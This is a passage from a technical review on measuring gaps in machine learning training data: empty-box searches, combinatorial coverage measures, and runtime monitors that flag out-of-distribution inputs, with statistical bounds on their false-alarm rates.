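|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.08 |
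| Power plant | 9,568 | 5 | 521 | 97 |
| Student knowledge | 100 | 5 | 1,524 | 0.44 |
| Tree wilt | 4,339 | 5 | 19,916 | 3.6 |

The student data originally had 255 samples, but the exact algorithm could not finish on all of them in a reasonable time. The randomised search found the same largest box as the exact algorithm each time, and was between 5 and about 5,500 times faster. These figures somewhat overstate its practical advantage, because Lemley and colleagues measured the time until it found the box that the exact algorithm had already identified. A user without that answer has to keep searching for a while after finding the largest box, because they can't tell that it is the largest.

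### Why random starts favour large holes

A random starting point in the unit cube lands in a box with probability equal to the box's volume. About 30% of starts land in a hole that covers 30% of the cube, but only one in a thousand lands in a hole that covers 0.1%. Lemley and colleagues compare this to throwing darts at a board covered in large and small rectangles. In one experiment on artificial data, only 14 of 108,509 starts led to a box with a volume of $1/n$ or less.

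However, the program can land in a hole and still grow a different box, as the example with five samples showed. Lemley and colleagues' main application shows how much this matters. They described 5,522 protein structures by 39 features, such as the number of atoms, the number of each type of amino acid and the surface area of the largest cavities. They ran the search 100 times with the first growth strategy, generating 100,000 boxes each time. Every run found the same largest box, with a volume of 0.4375.

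By the dart argument, nearly half of all starts should land in that box. Yet the runs went through an average of 2,724 boxes before finding it, with a range of 117 to 12,183. If starts landed in the box as often as its volume implies, only about one in 1,200 of the starts that landed there grew into it. The search still took far less computation than listing $10^{104}$ boxes, but a user who stopped after a few hundred starts would probably have missed the largest hole.

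The agreement between 100 runs is good evidence that more runs of the same kind would find the same box. It is weaker evidence that no larger box exists, because all the runs used the same growth strategy and so were biased towards the same shapes.

Lemley and colleagues also used the large holes to look for relationships between features. For example, they relate histidine counts between 81 and 144 in proteins to the counts of two other amino acids. But there may simply be a gap in the histidine counts. If the counts in the data run from 0 to 144, the gap from 81 to 144 covers 63/144 of the full range, which is exactly 0.4375. The largest hole in 39 dimensions would then be a gap in a single feature, just below a protein with an unusually high histidine count, and sorting one column would have been enough to find it.

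Extreme samples can create large holes in any data set that uses min-max scaling. In the California housing data, a few blocks have a far higher average occupancy than all the others, so a search would find enormous holes between those blocks and the rest. It is worth checking each feature separately for gaps, and perhaps dealing with the outliers, before searching for holes that involve several features.

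### Empty boxes in Iris and Cover Type

Ashmore and Hill found empty boxes that cover more than a quarter of the unit cube in both Iris and Cover Type. The Iris box spans the full range of the first two features, 0.15 to 1 on the third (petal length) and 0 to 0.38 on the fourth (petal width), so its volume is $0.85 \times 0.38 \approx 0.32$. The data therefore contains no flowers with long, narrow petals. Ashmore and Hill report that domain experts find such observations valuable.

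They plotted each box as a row of columns, one for each feature, and marked the box's bounds for that feature on each column. They warn that a box's size is hard to judge from these plots. A box that covers half the range of each of ten features looks large, but its volume is only $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1% of the unit cube. They therefore added a separate column for the volume.

Whether a quarter of the cube is a large hole depends on how large a hole randomly spread samples would leave. Any $n$ samples leave a hole with a volume of at least $1/(n+1)$, because cuts through every sample, all parallel to one face, divide the cube into at most $n+1$ empty slices. Lemley and colleagues use $1/n$ as the size below which a hole is not worth reporting. *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set* (Aistleitner, Hinrichs and Rudolf, 2015) proves that the unavoidable hole gets larger as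 the number of features increases, even for the best possible arrangement of samples.

Random samples leave larger holes than carefully arranged ones. Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues (2019), in *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points*, proved that if $n$ samples are uniformly distributed and $n > d$, the expected volume of the largest empty box is at most

$$\frac{9d}{n}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{e\,n}{d}\right)$$

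For Cover Type, this is about 0.19%. A hole of more than 25% is over 130 times larger, so it reflects something about the forest or the way the features were measured.

For Iris, the formula gives 1.11, which is useless because no box in the unit cube can have a volume above 1. A rougher calculation gives a useful limit. Each feature has 152 possible bounds (150 values and the two ends of the range), so there are about $10^{16}$ possible boxes. At most eight samples can set a box's bounds, and the other 142 or more must all miss the box for it to be empty. For a box with a volume of 0.32, the probability of this is about $0.68^{142}$, or roughly $10^{-24}$. Across all $10^{16}$ boxes, uniform samples would therefore leave an empty box this large in at most about one in a hundred million data sets.

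So chance does not explain the Iris hole, but it may not be a sign of missing data either. Petal length and width are strongly correlated, and correlated features leave empty corners in the unit cube. A botanist would have to decide whether irises with long, narrow petals cannot exist or were just not collected.

### The empty cube in Pen Digits

For Pen Digits, the search returned the entire interior of the unit cube as one empty box. People write digits in different sizes, so the data set's creators rescaled each digit separately. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Pen-Based Recognition of Handwritten Digits* (1998), the larger dimension of each digit, usually its height, runs from 0 to 100. Ashmore and Hill describe every digit as reaching 0 and 100 in both directions. Under either description, each sample has at least one coordinate at 0 and one at 100, so it lies on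 a face of the cube. The 2018 definition uses strict inequalities, so samples on the faces don't count as inside the box.

The result is correct and is an example of an impossible combination of values. The rescaling step cannot produce a digit with all 16 coordinates strictly between 0 and 100, so such an input would indicate a software fault, but an engineer can't learn anything about handwriting from the result.

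The same thing happens with any feature that has only two values. After scaling, a yes-or-no flag is always 0 or 1, so a single flag puts every sample on a face. If Ashmore and Hill had kept even one of Cover Type's 44 flags, the search would have returned the whole interior there too.

Ashmore and Hill got a useful result from Pen Digits by keeping only four of the 16 features, the coordinates of the pen's start and end points. Many samples then no longer lie on a face, because a digit can reach 0 and 100 in the middle of its path while starting and ending elsewhere. The search found a pair of rectangles on the writing surface such that no digit starts in one and ends in the other. A person can easily draw and check this result.

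A hole in four of the 16 features is also a hole in all 16, because a sample outside the box on any of the four is outside it whatever its other values. Leaving features out can still hide holes, since a region that is empty for one combination of the other 12 features may contain samples for another.

### Boxes without bounds

GapMiner, Zhang and colleagues' system, looks for empty spaces without using boxes. It places an agent at a random position and calculates the forces between the agent and its nearest samples, using a formula that physicists use for pairs of molecules. Samples push the agent away if it is too close and pull it back if it is too far. These forces move the agent to points that are well inside a gap but still near the data. Zhang and colleagues use these points to suggest new configurations of a computer system worth testing.

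A point in a gap is enough for someone who wants to know where to collect the next sample. Unlike a point, an empty box also shows how far the gap extends, so it can be written as a rule and used directly to check whether another input falls in the same gap.

### Single-class boxes

If each training sample has a class label, the same search can find boxes whose samples all belong to one class. Ashmore and Hill's procedure has four steps:

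1. Choose a class $C$ and temporarily remove all its samples from the training data.
2. Choose one of the removed samples as the starting point.
3. Grow an empty box around it among the samples that are left.
4. Put the samples of class $C$ back, and move each side of the box inwards until it touches a sample.

The box contains no samples of other classes, because it was empty when the samples of class $C$ were left out. It contains at least one sample of class $C$, because it started from one.

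In the earlier five-sample example, suppose (0.8, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.9) belong to class $C$ and the other three samples do not. We remove these two and start from (0.8, 0.6). The first box runs from 0.6 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.8 in the second. Equal growth extends it to 0.3 to 1 by 0.1 to 1, an area of 0.63. This box contains both samples of class $C$, and shrinking it to fit them leaves a box from 0.4 to 0.8 by 0.6 to 0.9, with an area of 0.12.

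The last step matters because most of the larger box was empty space, and there is no more reason to assign that space to class $C$ than to any other class. A search that started from another class could have included much of the same space. Shrinking the boxes reduces this overlap, but Ashmore and Hill note that it may not remove all of it. Like the training range, the shrunken box has to include its bounds.

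In Pen Digits, one such box contains more than 34% of all the 5s, and another contains more than 57% of all the 6s. (As with the density counts, Ashmore and Hill's program presumably included samples on the faces.) Each box covers less than 0.5% of the unit cube, so an engineer who tested a model on 1,000 uniformly random inputs would expect fewer than five to fall in each.

Ashmore and Hill suggest using the boxes to guide testing. If a model often predicts other classes for test inputs that fall in the box of 5s, those predictions need investigating. A few of them may still be correct, because a box that contains only 5s in the training data can contain other digits in new data.

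Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, measure how often this happens. They use single-class boxes as a classifier, which gives each input the class of the boxes it falls into. To build the boxes, their program repeatedly replaces two boxes of the same class with the smallest box that holds both, provided that this box contains no training samples of another class. They tested the classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The boxes covered 70.21% of the 10,000 test digits and gave the right class for 94.8% of those. Accuracy was 99.6% for 0s but only 85.3% for 9s. A model that disagrees with such a box on one input in twenty may therefore be no less accurate than the box.

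A program that generates test inputs by choosing each of the 16 coordinates independently at random within a box's bounds may produce a scribble instead of a 5, because the coordinates of a real 5 depend on one another. It is safer to test with real digits that fall in the box and were not used for training, or to have a person check the generated ones.

Ashmore and Hill's search also grows boxes without regard to how many samples of class $C$ they will contain. *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* (2002) defines the task more directly, as finding the box that contains as many samples of one class as possible and none of the other. This problem is NP-complete in general but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of features. The report presents an exact algorithm that discards groups of boxes that provably cannot beat the best one found so far, and applies it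 to nine data sets. For small problems, an engineer could use the algorithm to check how much the randomised search has missed.

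## Coverage of combinations of a few features

A randomised search for empty boxes can miss the largest one, and the engineer can't tell when it has. The engineer can avoid this by checking every box on a fixed list instead, if the list is short enough.

Suppose the engineer divides each of ten features into four bins. This divides the input domain into $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ cells, and 10,000 samples would leave at least 99% of them empty. If the engineer takes the features two at a time, there are 45 pairs with $4 \times 4 = 16$ combinations of bins each, or only 720 pair cells. Taking three at a time gives 120 triples with 64 combinations each, or 7,680 triple cells. In general, $d$ features with $b$ bins each give $b^d$ cells when all the features are combined, and $\binom{d}{t}\,b^t$ cells when they are taken $t$ at a time.

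A pair cell is a box that limits two features and spans the whole range of the others, so an empty one is easy to describe. Every sample lies in exactly one cell for each pair of features, so a program can find all the empty pair cells in one pass through the data.

Pair cells are also large enough that they are rarely empty by chance. If 150 samples were uniform over the unit cube, a given pair cell would be empty with probability $(15/16)^{150}$, or about 0.006%. An empty pair cell is therefore usually worth investigating. For a triple cell the probability is about 9%, so about 700 of the 7,680 triple cells would be empty by chance.

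### Coverage in software testing

The approach comes from software testing. A program might fail only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A tester who tries every pair of values will find this fault without trying every combination of all the inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied the software failures in 15 years of medical device recalls. A single factor caused 65% of the faults, and one or two factors caused 96%, according to *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023). Studies of browsers, servers and other software found no failure involving more than six factors.

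Kuhn leaves open whether the same holds for autonomous systems. The software figures are weak evidence here, since a neural network may combine thousands of pixels in a single decision.

Testers can generate a covering array, a set of tests that contains every combination of values for every $t$ inputs. For a fixed $t$ and a fixed number of values per input, its size grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, as Lanus and Freeman (2025) explain in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*. Engineers who can't control how their training data arises can't arrange it this way, but they can measure how many of the combinations it contains. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues proposed this measurement for existing sets of software tests in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (2013).

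Let $U^t$ be the set of all possible combinations of $t$ features with one bin for each, and let $D^t$ be the set of those that occur in a data set $D$. The total $t$-way coverage of $D$ is

$$CC_t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

Lanus and Freeman illustrate it with four animals and three two-valued features:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
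| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

Three pairs of features with four combinations each make 12 pair cells. Ten of them contain an animal, so the 2-way coverage is $10/12 \approx 0.83$. No animal in the table has hair and lays eggs, and none lays eggs and lives in the ocean. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, by Simos, Kleine and colleagues, also defines a stricter measure called simple coverage, which is the share of feature groups with no combination missing. Here it is 1/3, because hair and habitat are the only complete pair.

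Full 2-way coverage would still leave some combinations of three features uncovered. An adder is a snake that is hairless, gives birth to live young and can live in woods. The table already has each pair of these properties, since the orca is hairless and bears live young, the owl is hairless and can live in woods, and the wolf bears live young and can live in woods. A 2-way check therefore would not flag the adder as new, although no animal in the table has all three properties.

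### Comparing two data sets

Total coverage compares the data with everything that could occur. To detect a distribution shift, it is more useful to compare the training data with the data met in operation. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for this, set-difference coverage. If $S^t$ contains the combinations in the training data and $O^t$ those in the operational data, it is

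$$SDCC_t(O \setminus S) = \frac{|O^t \setminus S^t|}{|O^t|}$$

This measure is the share of combinations of feature values in the operational data that are absent from the training data. A value of 0 means the training data contains all of these combinations, and 1 means it contains none.

Suppose a model is trained on the four animals and its operational data consists of a wolf and a penguin. These two have six pairs of properties between them, and the only new pair is laying eggs and living in the ocean, so the set difference is $1/6 \approx 0.17$. In the other direction, five of the ten training combinations are absent from the operational data, so the value is 0.5. The first value measures how much is new in operation, and the second measures how much of the training data's variety is missing there.

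### Missing combinations and accuracy

Lanus and colleagues tested the measure on satellite images used to train a model to detect airplanes. They had 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California, described by 12 features with three bins each, which gives 594 pair cells. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the northern images covered 93% of these cells and the southern images 83%. About 12% of the combinations in the northern images were absent from the southern images, but only 2% of those in the southern images were absent from the northern images.

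The model trained on southern images lost accuracy on northern ones. The model trained on northern images had no such drop in the south, even though it was trained on half as many images. The set difference therefore predicted the direction correctly, whereas data set size would have suggested the opposite. However, this is only one pair of regions, and a random guess would have been right half the time. Kuhn says much more work is needed to understand how the set difference relates to accuracy.

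A more detailed experiment had mixed results. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotation angles. They described each image by four features: the digit it shows, whether that digit has a closed loop, its average brightness (sorted into four bins), and a region. To assign regions, they compressed the images with an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a short list of numbers), reduced the result to two dimensions, and divided the plane into 25 squares. They counted an image as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of feature values was absent from the upright digits.

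| Rotation | Accuracy | Share of rotated combinations absent from upright data | Share of upright combinations absent from rotated data | Uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 4% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 17% | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 21% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
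| 75° | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 32% | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The third column, the set difference from operation to training, barely changes while accuracy falls sharply. The correlation Cody and colleagues report is with the fourth column, the combinations that disappear when the digits are rotated. The results for individual images are more encouraging, because the network did worse on uncovered images at every angle. But it also failed on most covered images once the rotation reached 45°, and at 90° about 65% of its errors were on covered images.

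An engineer couldn't use these four features on unlabeled data in operation, since two of them come from the correct digit. The result also depends on the region feature. Without it, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation hardly affects the other three features.

The two groups of experiments also gave different results on how to fill the gaps. With the satellite images, Lanus and Freeman report that retraining on a few images with missing combinations gave higher accuracy than retraining on the same number of random images. With the digits, retraining only on uncovered images brought no improvement, and adding 50 or 100 of them to a random sample made the results worse. Adding images from any region that contained an uncovered image did help. Missing combinations may therefore be more useful for deciding where to collect data than for choosing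 individual samples.

### Projection coverage for driving scenarios

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply the same idea to automated driving and add a required number of samples for each cell. Experts describe a scenario by conditions such as the weather and the number of lanes, each with a few possible values. Projecting the data onto $k$ conditions means ignoring all the others, so projection coverage with $k = 2$ is about pair cells. Twenty conditions with three values each have about 3.5 billion full cells, 1,710 pair cells and 30,780 triple cells. (The paper gives 10,260 triple cells, an arithmetic slip.)

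The experts also give each value a whole number as its weight. A cell normally requires as many samples as the product of its values' weights. If rain has weight 3 and an oncoming vehicle has weight 2, the data needs six images of oncoming vehicles in the rain. With $n_c$ for the number of samples in cell $c$ and $w_c$ for the required number, the coverage is

$$\frac{\sum_c \min(n_c, w_c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

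where the sums run over all possible cells for every group of $k$ conditions. Surplus samples in one cell can't compensate for a shortage in another.

Cheng and colleagues give an example with three conditions, three values each and a weight of 2 for every value. Their six samples are three of one scenario, two of a second and one of a third, and no two scenarios share a value. The three values of each condition therefore have three, two and one samples. At most two samples count per value, so the coverage of single conditions is 15/18, or 83%. Each combination of two values requires four samples, so all six samples count for each of the three pairs of conditions, but the coverage is only 18/108, or 17%.

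They also built a program that proposes missing scenarios. Their example has three kinds of weather and five two-valued conditions, including the number of lanes and which lane the car is in. This gives 70 pairs of values, but one is impossible because a car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. Starting from five images, the program proposed six more scenarios, and a driving simulator produced the images. The 11 images covered all 69 possible pairs, whereas covering every possible full combination would take 72 images. The example shows that the method is practical, but it doesn't test whether the extra images make a detector more reliable.

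The difficulty of finding the smallest set of additional scenarios depends on $k$. For single conditions without constraints, a simple algorithm is enough. For each condition, it gives the new scenario a value that still lacks samples, if there is one. The number of scenarios it adds is at most the number of values times the largest weight. For triples, Cheng and colleagues prove that even deciding whether one more scenario can raise the coverage by a given amount is NP-hard.

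Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses with three variables each. Each clause rules out one combination of values for its three variables, and the proof marks that combination as already covered. A scenario that fills a new cell for every triple then exists only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses. For pairs, they cite a survey that lists the complexity of finding a minimum test set as an open question. Their program adds one scenario at a time, using integer programming to fill as much of the remaining shortage as possible. This greedy approach doesn't guarantee the smallest set.

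*WM-Cov* (2026), on simulated driving, also uses weights, but applies them to single-feature coverage. It combines the weighted average with pairwise coverage because driving failures often arise from an interaction between the context and the car's behaviour.

### Choosing bins and features

Coverage depends heavily on the bins. In the earlier example, two scaled features never differ by more than 0.1. With four equal bins per feature, a large data set fills 10 of the 16 pair cells, for a coverage of 63%. With ten bins, it fills 28 of 100, or 28%. Percentages are therefore comparable only between data sets that use the same bins.

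Wide bins can also hide a gap. If the drone's heights run from 0 to 400 feet and are split into four bins of equal width, the lowest bin ends at 100 feet, so a faulty altimeter's reading of 90 feet on the ground falls in the same bin as a correct reading of 0. Extreme values make the bins wider still, and in the Californian housing data nearly every block would fall in the lowest bin for occupancy. Bins with equal numbers of samples avoid this but, like scaled ranks, ignore how far apart the values are. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also requires driving tests at the upper and lower bounds of each bin where feasible, which at least checks behaviour near the edges.

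Cells for combinations that cannot occur lower total coverage no matter how much data the engineer collects. In the digit experiment, the digit determines whether there is a closed loop, so half of the 20 cells for those two features must stay empty. Cheng and colleagues let experts state such rules and leave the impossible cells out of the denominator. Set-difference coverage avoids the problem because its denominator includes only combinations that occurred in operation.

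What 2-way coverage guarantees also depends on how the engineer divides a situation into features. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, gives an example in which both the image and the text can change. If one feature lists all the image variants and another lists all the text variants, 2-way coverage requires testing every image variant with every text variant. Splitting each feature into the kind of change and its level allows a smaller set of tests, but full 2-way coverage then no longer guarantees that all of these pairings are tested.

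Images have no short list of ready-made features, and most combinations of pixel values are meaningless, so engineers often use metadata instead, such as the season or the time of day. The analysis then misses any condition that nobody recorded. Lanus and colleagues describe a classifier for huskies and wolves that had learned to detect snow instead, because its training data lacked combinations such as huskies in snow. A table of species and time of day would not reveal this gap. In their guidance on *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson likewise count an inappropriate correlation between animals and backgrounds as a sign that an image data set is incomplete.

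Lanus and colleagues tested which metadata matter for RarePlanes, a set of satellite images with labelled aircraft. They left a combination out of the training data, trained a new model and compared its results on test images with and without that combination, keeping the size of the training set constant. Leaving out combinations involving biome or hour of day affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that are real) and recall (the share of real aircraft found), with p-values below 0.003. For image resolution, the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.03. Season had an apparent effect only on recall ($p = 0.04$), and the satellite's viewing angle had none. The result for season is weak, since ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about 40% of the time. The method requires a lot of computation, because every combination left out requires another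 training run.

### Presence and frequency

A single sample is enough to cover a cell. This suits ordinary software, where one test with the right combination will often expose a fault. But as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out, a model learns from repetition, so one occurrence may not influence it. For example, adding one sample of a husky in snow would fill the empty cell in the table but probably wouldn't change the classifier.

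The set difference also ignores how often each combination occurs in operation. If the model trained on four animals were given one wolf and 999 penguins, the value would still be 1/6. Cody and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared a training set of digits rotated by 15° with one that combined rotations of 0°, 15° and 30°. They trained a network on each set and tested both networks on 30,000 digits rotated by 30°, 45° and 60°. The set difference was almost the same, at 0.078 and 0.070, but the first training set left 1,337 test images uncovered and the second only 232. The second network was also more accurate on covered images (0.85 against 0.75). Coverage may not be the reason, though, because that network's training set was larger (12,000 images against 9,000) and included one of the test angles.

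An obvious remedy is to require a minimum count for each cell. The weights in projection coverage serve this purpose, and *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* sets minimum numbers of tests for selected full cells as well as covering pairs or triples of influential factors. But evening out the counts doesn't always improve the model. In a pilot study with classical learning algorithms, Lanus and colleagues found that uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict which would happen, and adding data did not always remove the effect.

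*TestifAI* (2026) similarly criticizes combinatorial tests for neural networks because they are designed to produce diverse inputs without predicting how a combination will affect the model. *M$^3$-Test* therefore judges a set of tests by how many failures it exposes on requests that the model handled correctly before the image or text changed.

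## Checking one operational input

A monitor can detect when a deployed model's input falls in a gap in the training data, even though an engineer can't fill the gap before the next input arrives. Ashmore and Hill propose two checks. The monitor first checks whether any scaled feature is below 0 or above 1, which would put the input outside the training range. If not, it checks whether the input falls inside one of the large empty boxes that the randomised search found before deployment. An input that is outside the range or inside an empty box may indicate a distribution shift.

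A new iris might have a scaled petal length of 0.8, a scaled petal width of 0.2, and ordinary values for the other two features. It passes the range check but fails the second check because it lies inside the largest empty box in the Iris data, which covers petal lengths from 0.15 to 1 and petal widths from 0 to 0.38. A monitor for Iris with 100 stored boxes needs at most 808 comparisons per input, eight for each box and eight for the range check.

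Ashmore and Hill advise some leeway, because a single input just outside the training range, or just inside an empty box, is unlikely to represent a significant shift. They don't say how much, and the right amount depends on the feature. If a feature is uniform between two fixed limits, 150 samples come within about 0.7% of each limit on average, and a 5% margin removes nearly all false alarms. If large values become exponentially rarer, the same margin removes only about a quarter of the false alarms at the upper end. In the Californian housing data, a 5% margin adds 60 people per household to a range that a few extreme blocks had already made far too wide.

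A margin on the range check can also let an input outside the range of the data pass both checks. With a margin of 5%, a flower with a petal length of 1.02 and a width of 0.2 passes the range check. It also passes the second check because the empty box ends at a length of 1, even though the flower is further from the data than the one with a length of 0.8. The remedy is to extend an empty box outwards without limit wherever one of its sides lies on a face of the unit cube.

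### How often an ordinary input fails the range check

Suppose a new input comes from the same continuous distribution as the $n$ training samples, and that all of them are independent. For any one feature, there are now $n+1$ values, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The new value is therefore the largest with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the smallest with the same probability. It lies outside the training range for that feature with probability $2/(n+1)$. With $d$ features, the probability that at least one value is outside can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

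$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2d}{n+1}$$

For Iris, this is 8/151, or 5.3%. For Cover Type, it is 0.0034%, or about one input in 29,000.

The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on how the features are related. Relations between features usually make the true rate lower than the formula gives. For 150 samples and four features, the rate is 5.2% if the features are independent and 1.3% if they all rise and fall together. Tied values also lower the rate, since an input that equals the training maximum is still within the range. In Pen Digits, preprocessing puts every coordinate between 0 and 100. If the training data reaches both limits for every coordinate, the range check can never reject a correctly processed digit, however unusual.

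A low false alarm rate can still produce many alarms. If the drone's training data has 100,000 independent readings, the limit on that rate is 0.008%, but at ten readings per second that allows about three false alarms per hour of flight.

The independence assumption is doubtful for such data, because readings from the same flight resemble one another. Suppose the 100,000 readings come from only 20 flights, each with its own weather. A 21st flight then has a 1/21 chance of setting a new maximum for a given feature, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With four features, the probability that an ordinary flight triggers at least one alarm could be as high as 8/21, or 38%. This probability depends on the number of flights, and recording more readings on each flight barely reduces it.

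False alarms can also concentrate in rare conditions. If 100 of 10,000 independent samples come from gusty weather, the overall false-alarm rate is at most 0.08%, but the rate for gusty inputs can be as high as 8/101, or 7.9%. Both rates can reach their limits at once, and then nearly every false alarm occurs in gusts, when the operator may least want one.

### Guarantees for a particular training set

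The 5.3% for Iris is an average over all the sets of 150 flowers that someone might have collected. A deployed monitor uses one set, which may contain no large flowers. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, distinguishes coverage on average from a tolerance region, which contains at least a stated share of the distribution with a stated confidence. For a monitor, the share outside the region is the false-alarm rate that the operator will see.

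Learning theory has a short proof that the training range is a tolerance region. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, consider a program that must learn what "medium build" means from the heights and weights of men, each with a label that says whether his build is medium. The program uses the smallest rectangle that contains every man of medium build. If all the samples have the positive label, this rectangle is the training range. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable share outside it, and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of an unlucky training set. The argument for $d$ features then has four steps:

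1. At each end of each feature's distribution, mark off a strip that has probability $\varepsilon/2d$. There are $2d$ strips.
2. If every strip contains a training sample, the training range reaches into every strip. Everything outside the range then lies in the strips, which have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$.
3. All $n$ samples miss a given strip with probability $(1-\varepsilon/2d)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon/2d}$.
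4. The probability that they miss at least one of the strips is therefore at most $2d\,e^{-n\varepsilon/2d}$.

Setting this last expression to at most $\delta$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

For ten features, a share of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 12,000 samples. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases this to only about 19,800, because $\delta$ is inside the logarithm.

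These numbers are higher than necessary, as results from the 1940s show. According to Hulsman, the statistician Samuel Wilks wrote the first important paper on the subject in 1941. Wilks considered a single feature and used two of the sorted sample values as the limits of an interval. The share of the distribution between these limits varies from sample to sample, but how it varies doesn't depend on the distribution, so statisticians call such limits distribution-free. With the smallest and largest values as limits, 93 samples are enough to cover 95% of any continuous distribution with 95% confidence.

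*Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (Li and Liu, 2008) explains that Abraham Wald extended the method to several features in 1943 by applying it to one feature after another. The procedure takes the smallest and largest values of the first feature as its bounds and sets aside the two samples that have them. It then finds the bounds for the second feature among the remaining $n-2$ samples, sets aside another two, and continues until every feature has bounds. The resulting box lies within the training range because all its bounds are values from the training data.

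Tukey (1947), in *Non-Parametric Estimation II. Statistically Equivalent Blocks and Tolerance Regions*, generalised Wald's principle to many other ways of cutting up the input domain. In each of them, $n$ samples divide it into $n+1$ blocks whose probabilities vary randomly but follow the same law. Wald's box leaves out $2d$ of these blocks, and the probability that they contain more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution is

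$$\sum_{k=0}^{2d-1} \binom{n}{k}\,\varepsilon^k (1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}$$

This is the probability of fewer than $2d$ successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $\varepsilon$. For ten features, a share of 1% and 95% confidence, about 2,800 samples are enough. Since the training range contains Wald's box, it needs no more than that. The table gives the resulting limits on the false-alarm rate of the training range:

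| Data set | Average over training sets | 95% confidence, strip argument | 95% confidence, Wald's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5.3% | 27% | 8.6% |
| Pen Digits | 0.43% | 2.8% | 0.56% |
| Cover Type | 0.0034% | 0.021% | 0.0048% |

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) treats these regions as a special case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach guaranteed error rates to a model's outputs. It notes that a region that leaves out a share $\varepsilon$ of the $n+1$ blocks has an expected coverage of exactly $1-\varepsilon$. For Wald's box, the expected share outside is $2d/(n+1)$, as in the simple ranking argument. All these results require independent samples from an unchanged distribution, so they don't solve the problem of the 20 flights.

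### Volume and probability of an empty box

The false-alarm rate of the second check is the probability that an ordinary input falls in a stored empty box. If an engineer chose a box before looking at the data, and it had probability $q$, all $n$ samples would miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. If the box were empty, its probability would then be at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. But the search uses the data to find the largest empty box, and with so many possible boxes, some will be empty by chance, so a valid limit has to hold for all boxes at once.

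Blumer and colleagues obtain such limits from the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of shapes is. A family shatters a set of points if, for every subset of the points, some shape in the family contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter.

Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have a VC dimension of four. If four points sit at the midpoints of a square's sides, then for every subset of them, some rectangle contains exactly that subset. This fails for any five points. The smallest rectangle that contains all five has a point on each side. Choosing one point from each side leaves at least one point over, and any rectangle that contains the chosen points contains that one too. The same reasoning gives boxes with $d$ features a VC dimension of $2d$.

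The proof of the limit imagines a second set of $n$ samples from the same distribution. If the first set missed a box with probability above $\varepsilon$, the second would probably have at least $\varepsilon n/2$ samples in it. Now shuffle the $2n$ samples together and split them in half at random. The probability that all the samples in that box end up in the second half is at most $2^{-\varepsilon n/2}$. There are infinitely many boxes, but because of their VC dimension they can pick out at most $(en/d)^{2d}$ different subsets of the $2n$ samples. The probability that any box with probability above $\varepsilon$ is empty is therefore at most $2\,(en/d)^{2d}\,2^{-\varepsilon n/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

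$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{n}\left(2d\,\log_2\frac{en}{d} + \log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

With 95% confidence, every empty box in Cover Type has a probability of at most 0.12%. The largest one Ashmore and Hill found fills more than a quarter of the unit cube. If faulty equipment produced uniformly random values for all ten features, more than a quarter of its outputs would land in this box, at least 200 times the rate for ordinary patches of forest. Such a box is worth storing because it causes few false alarms and covers much of the input domain. The limit applies to all empty boxes simultaneously, so ten stored boxes have a total probability of at most 1.2%.

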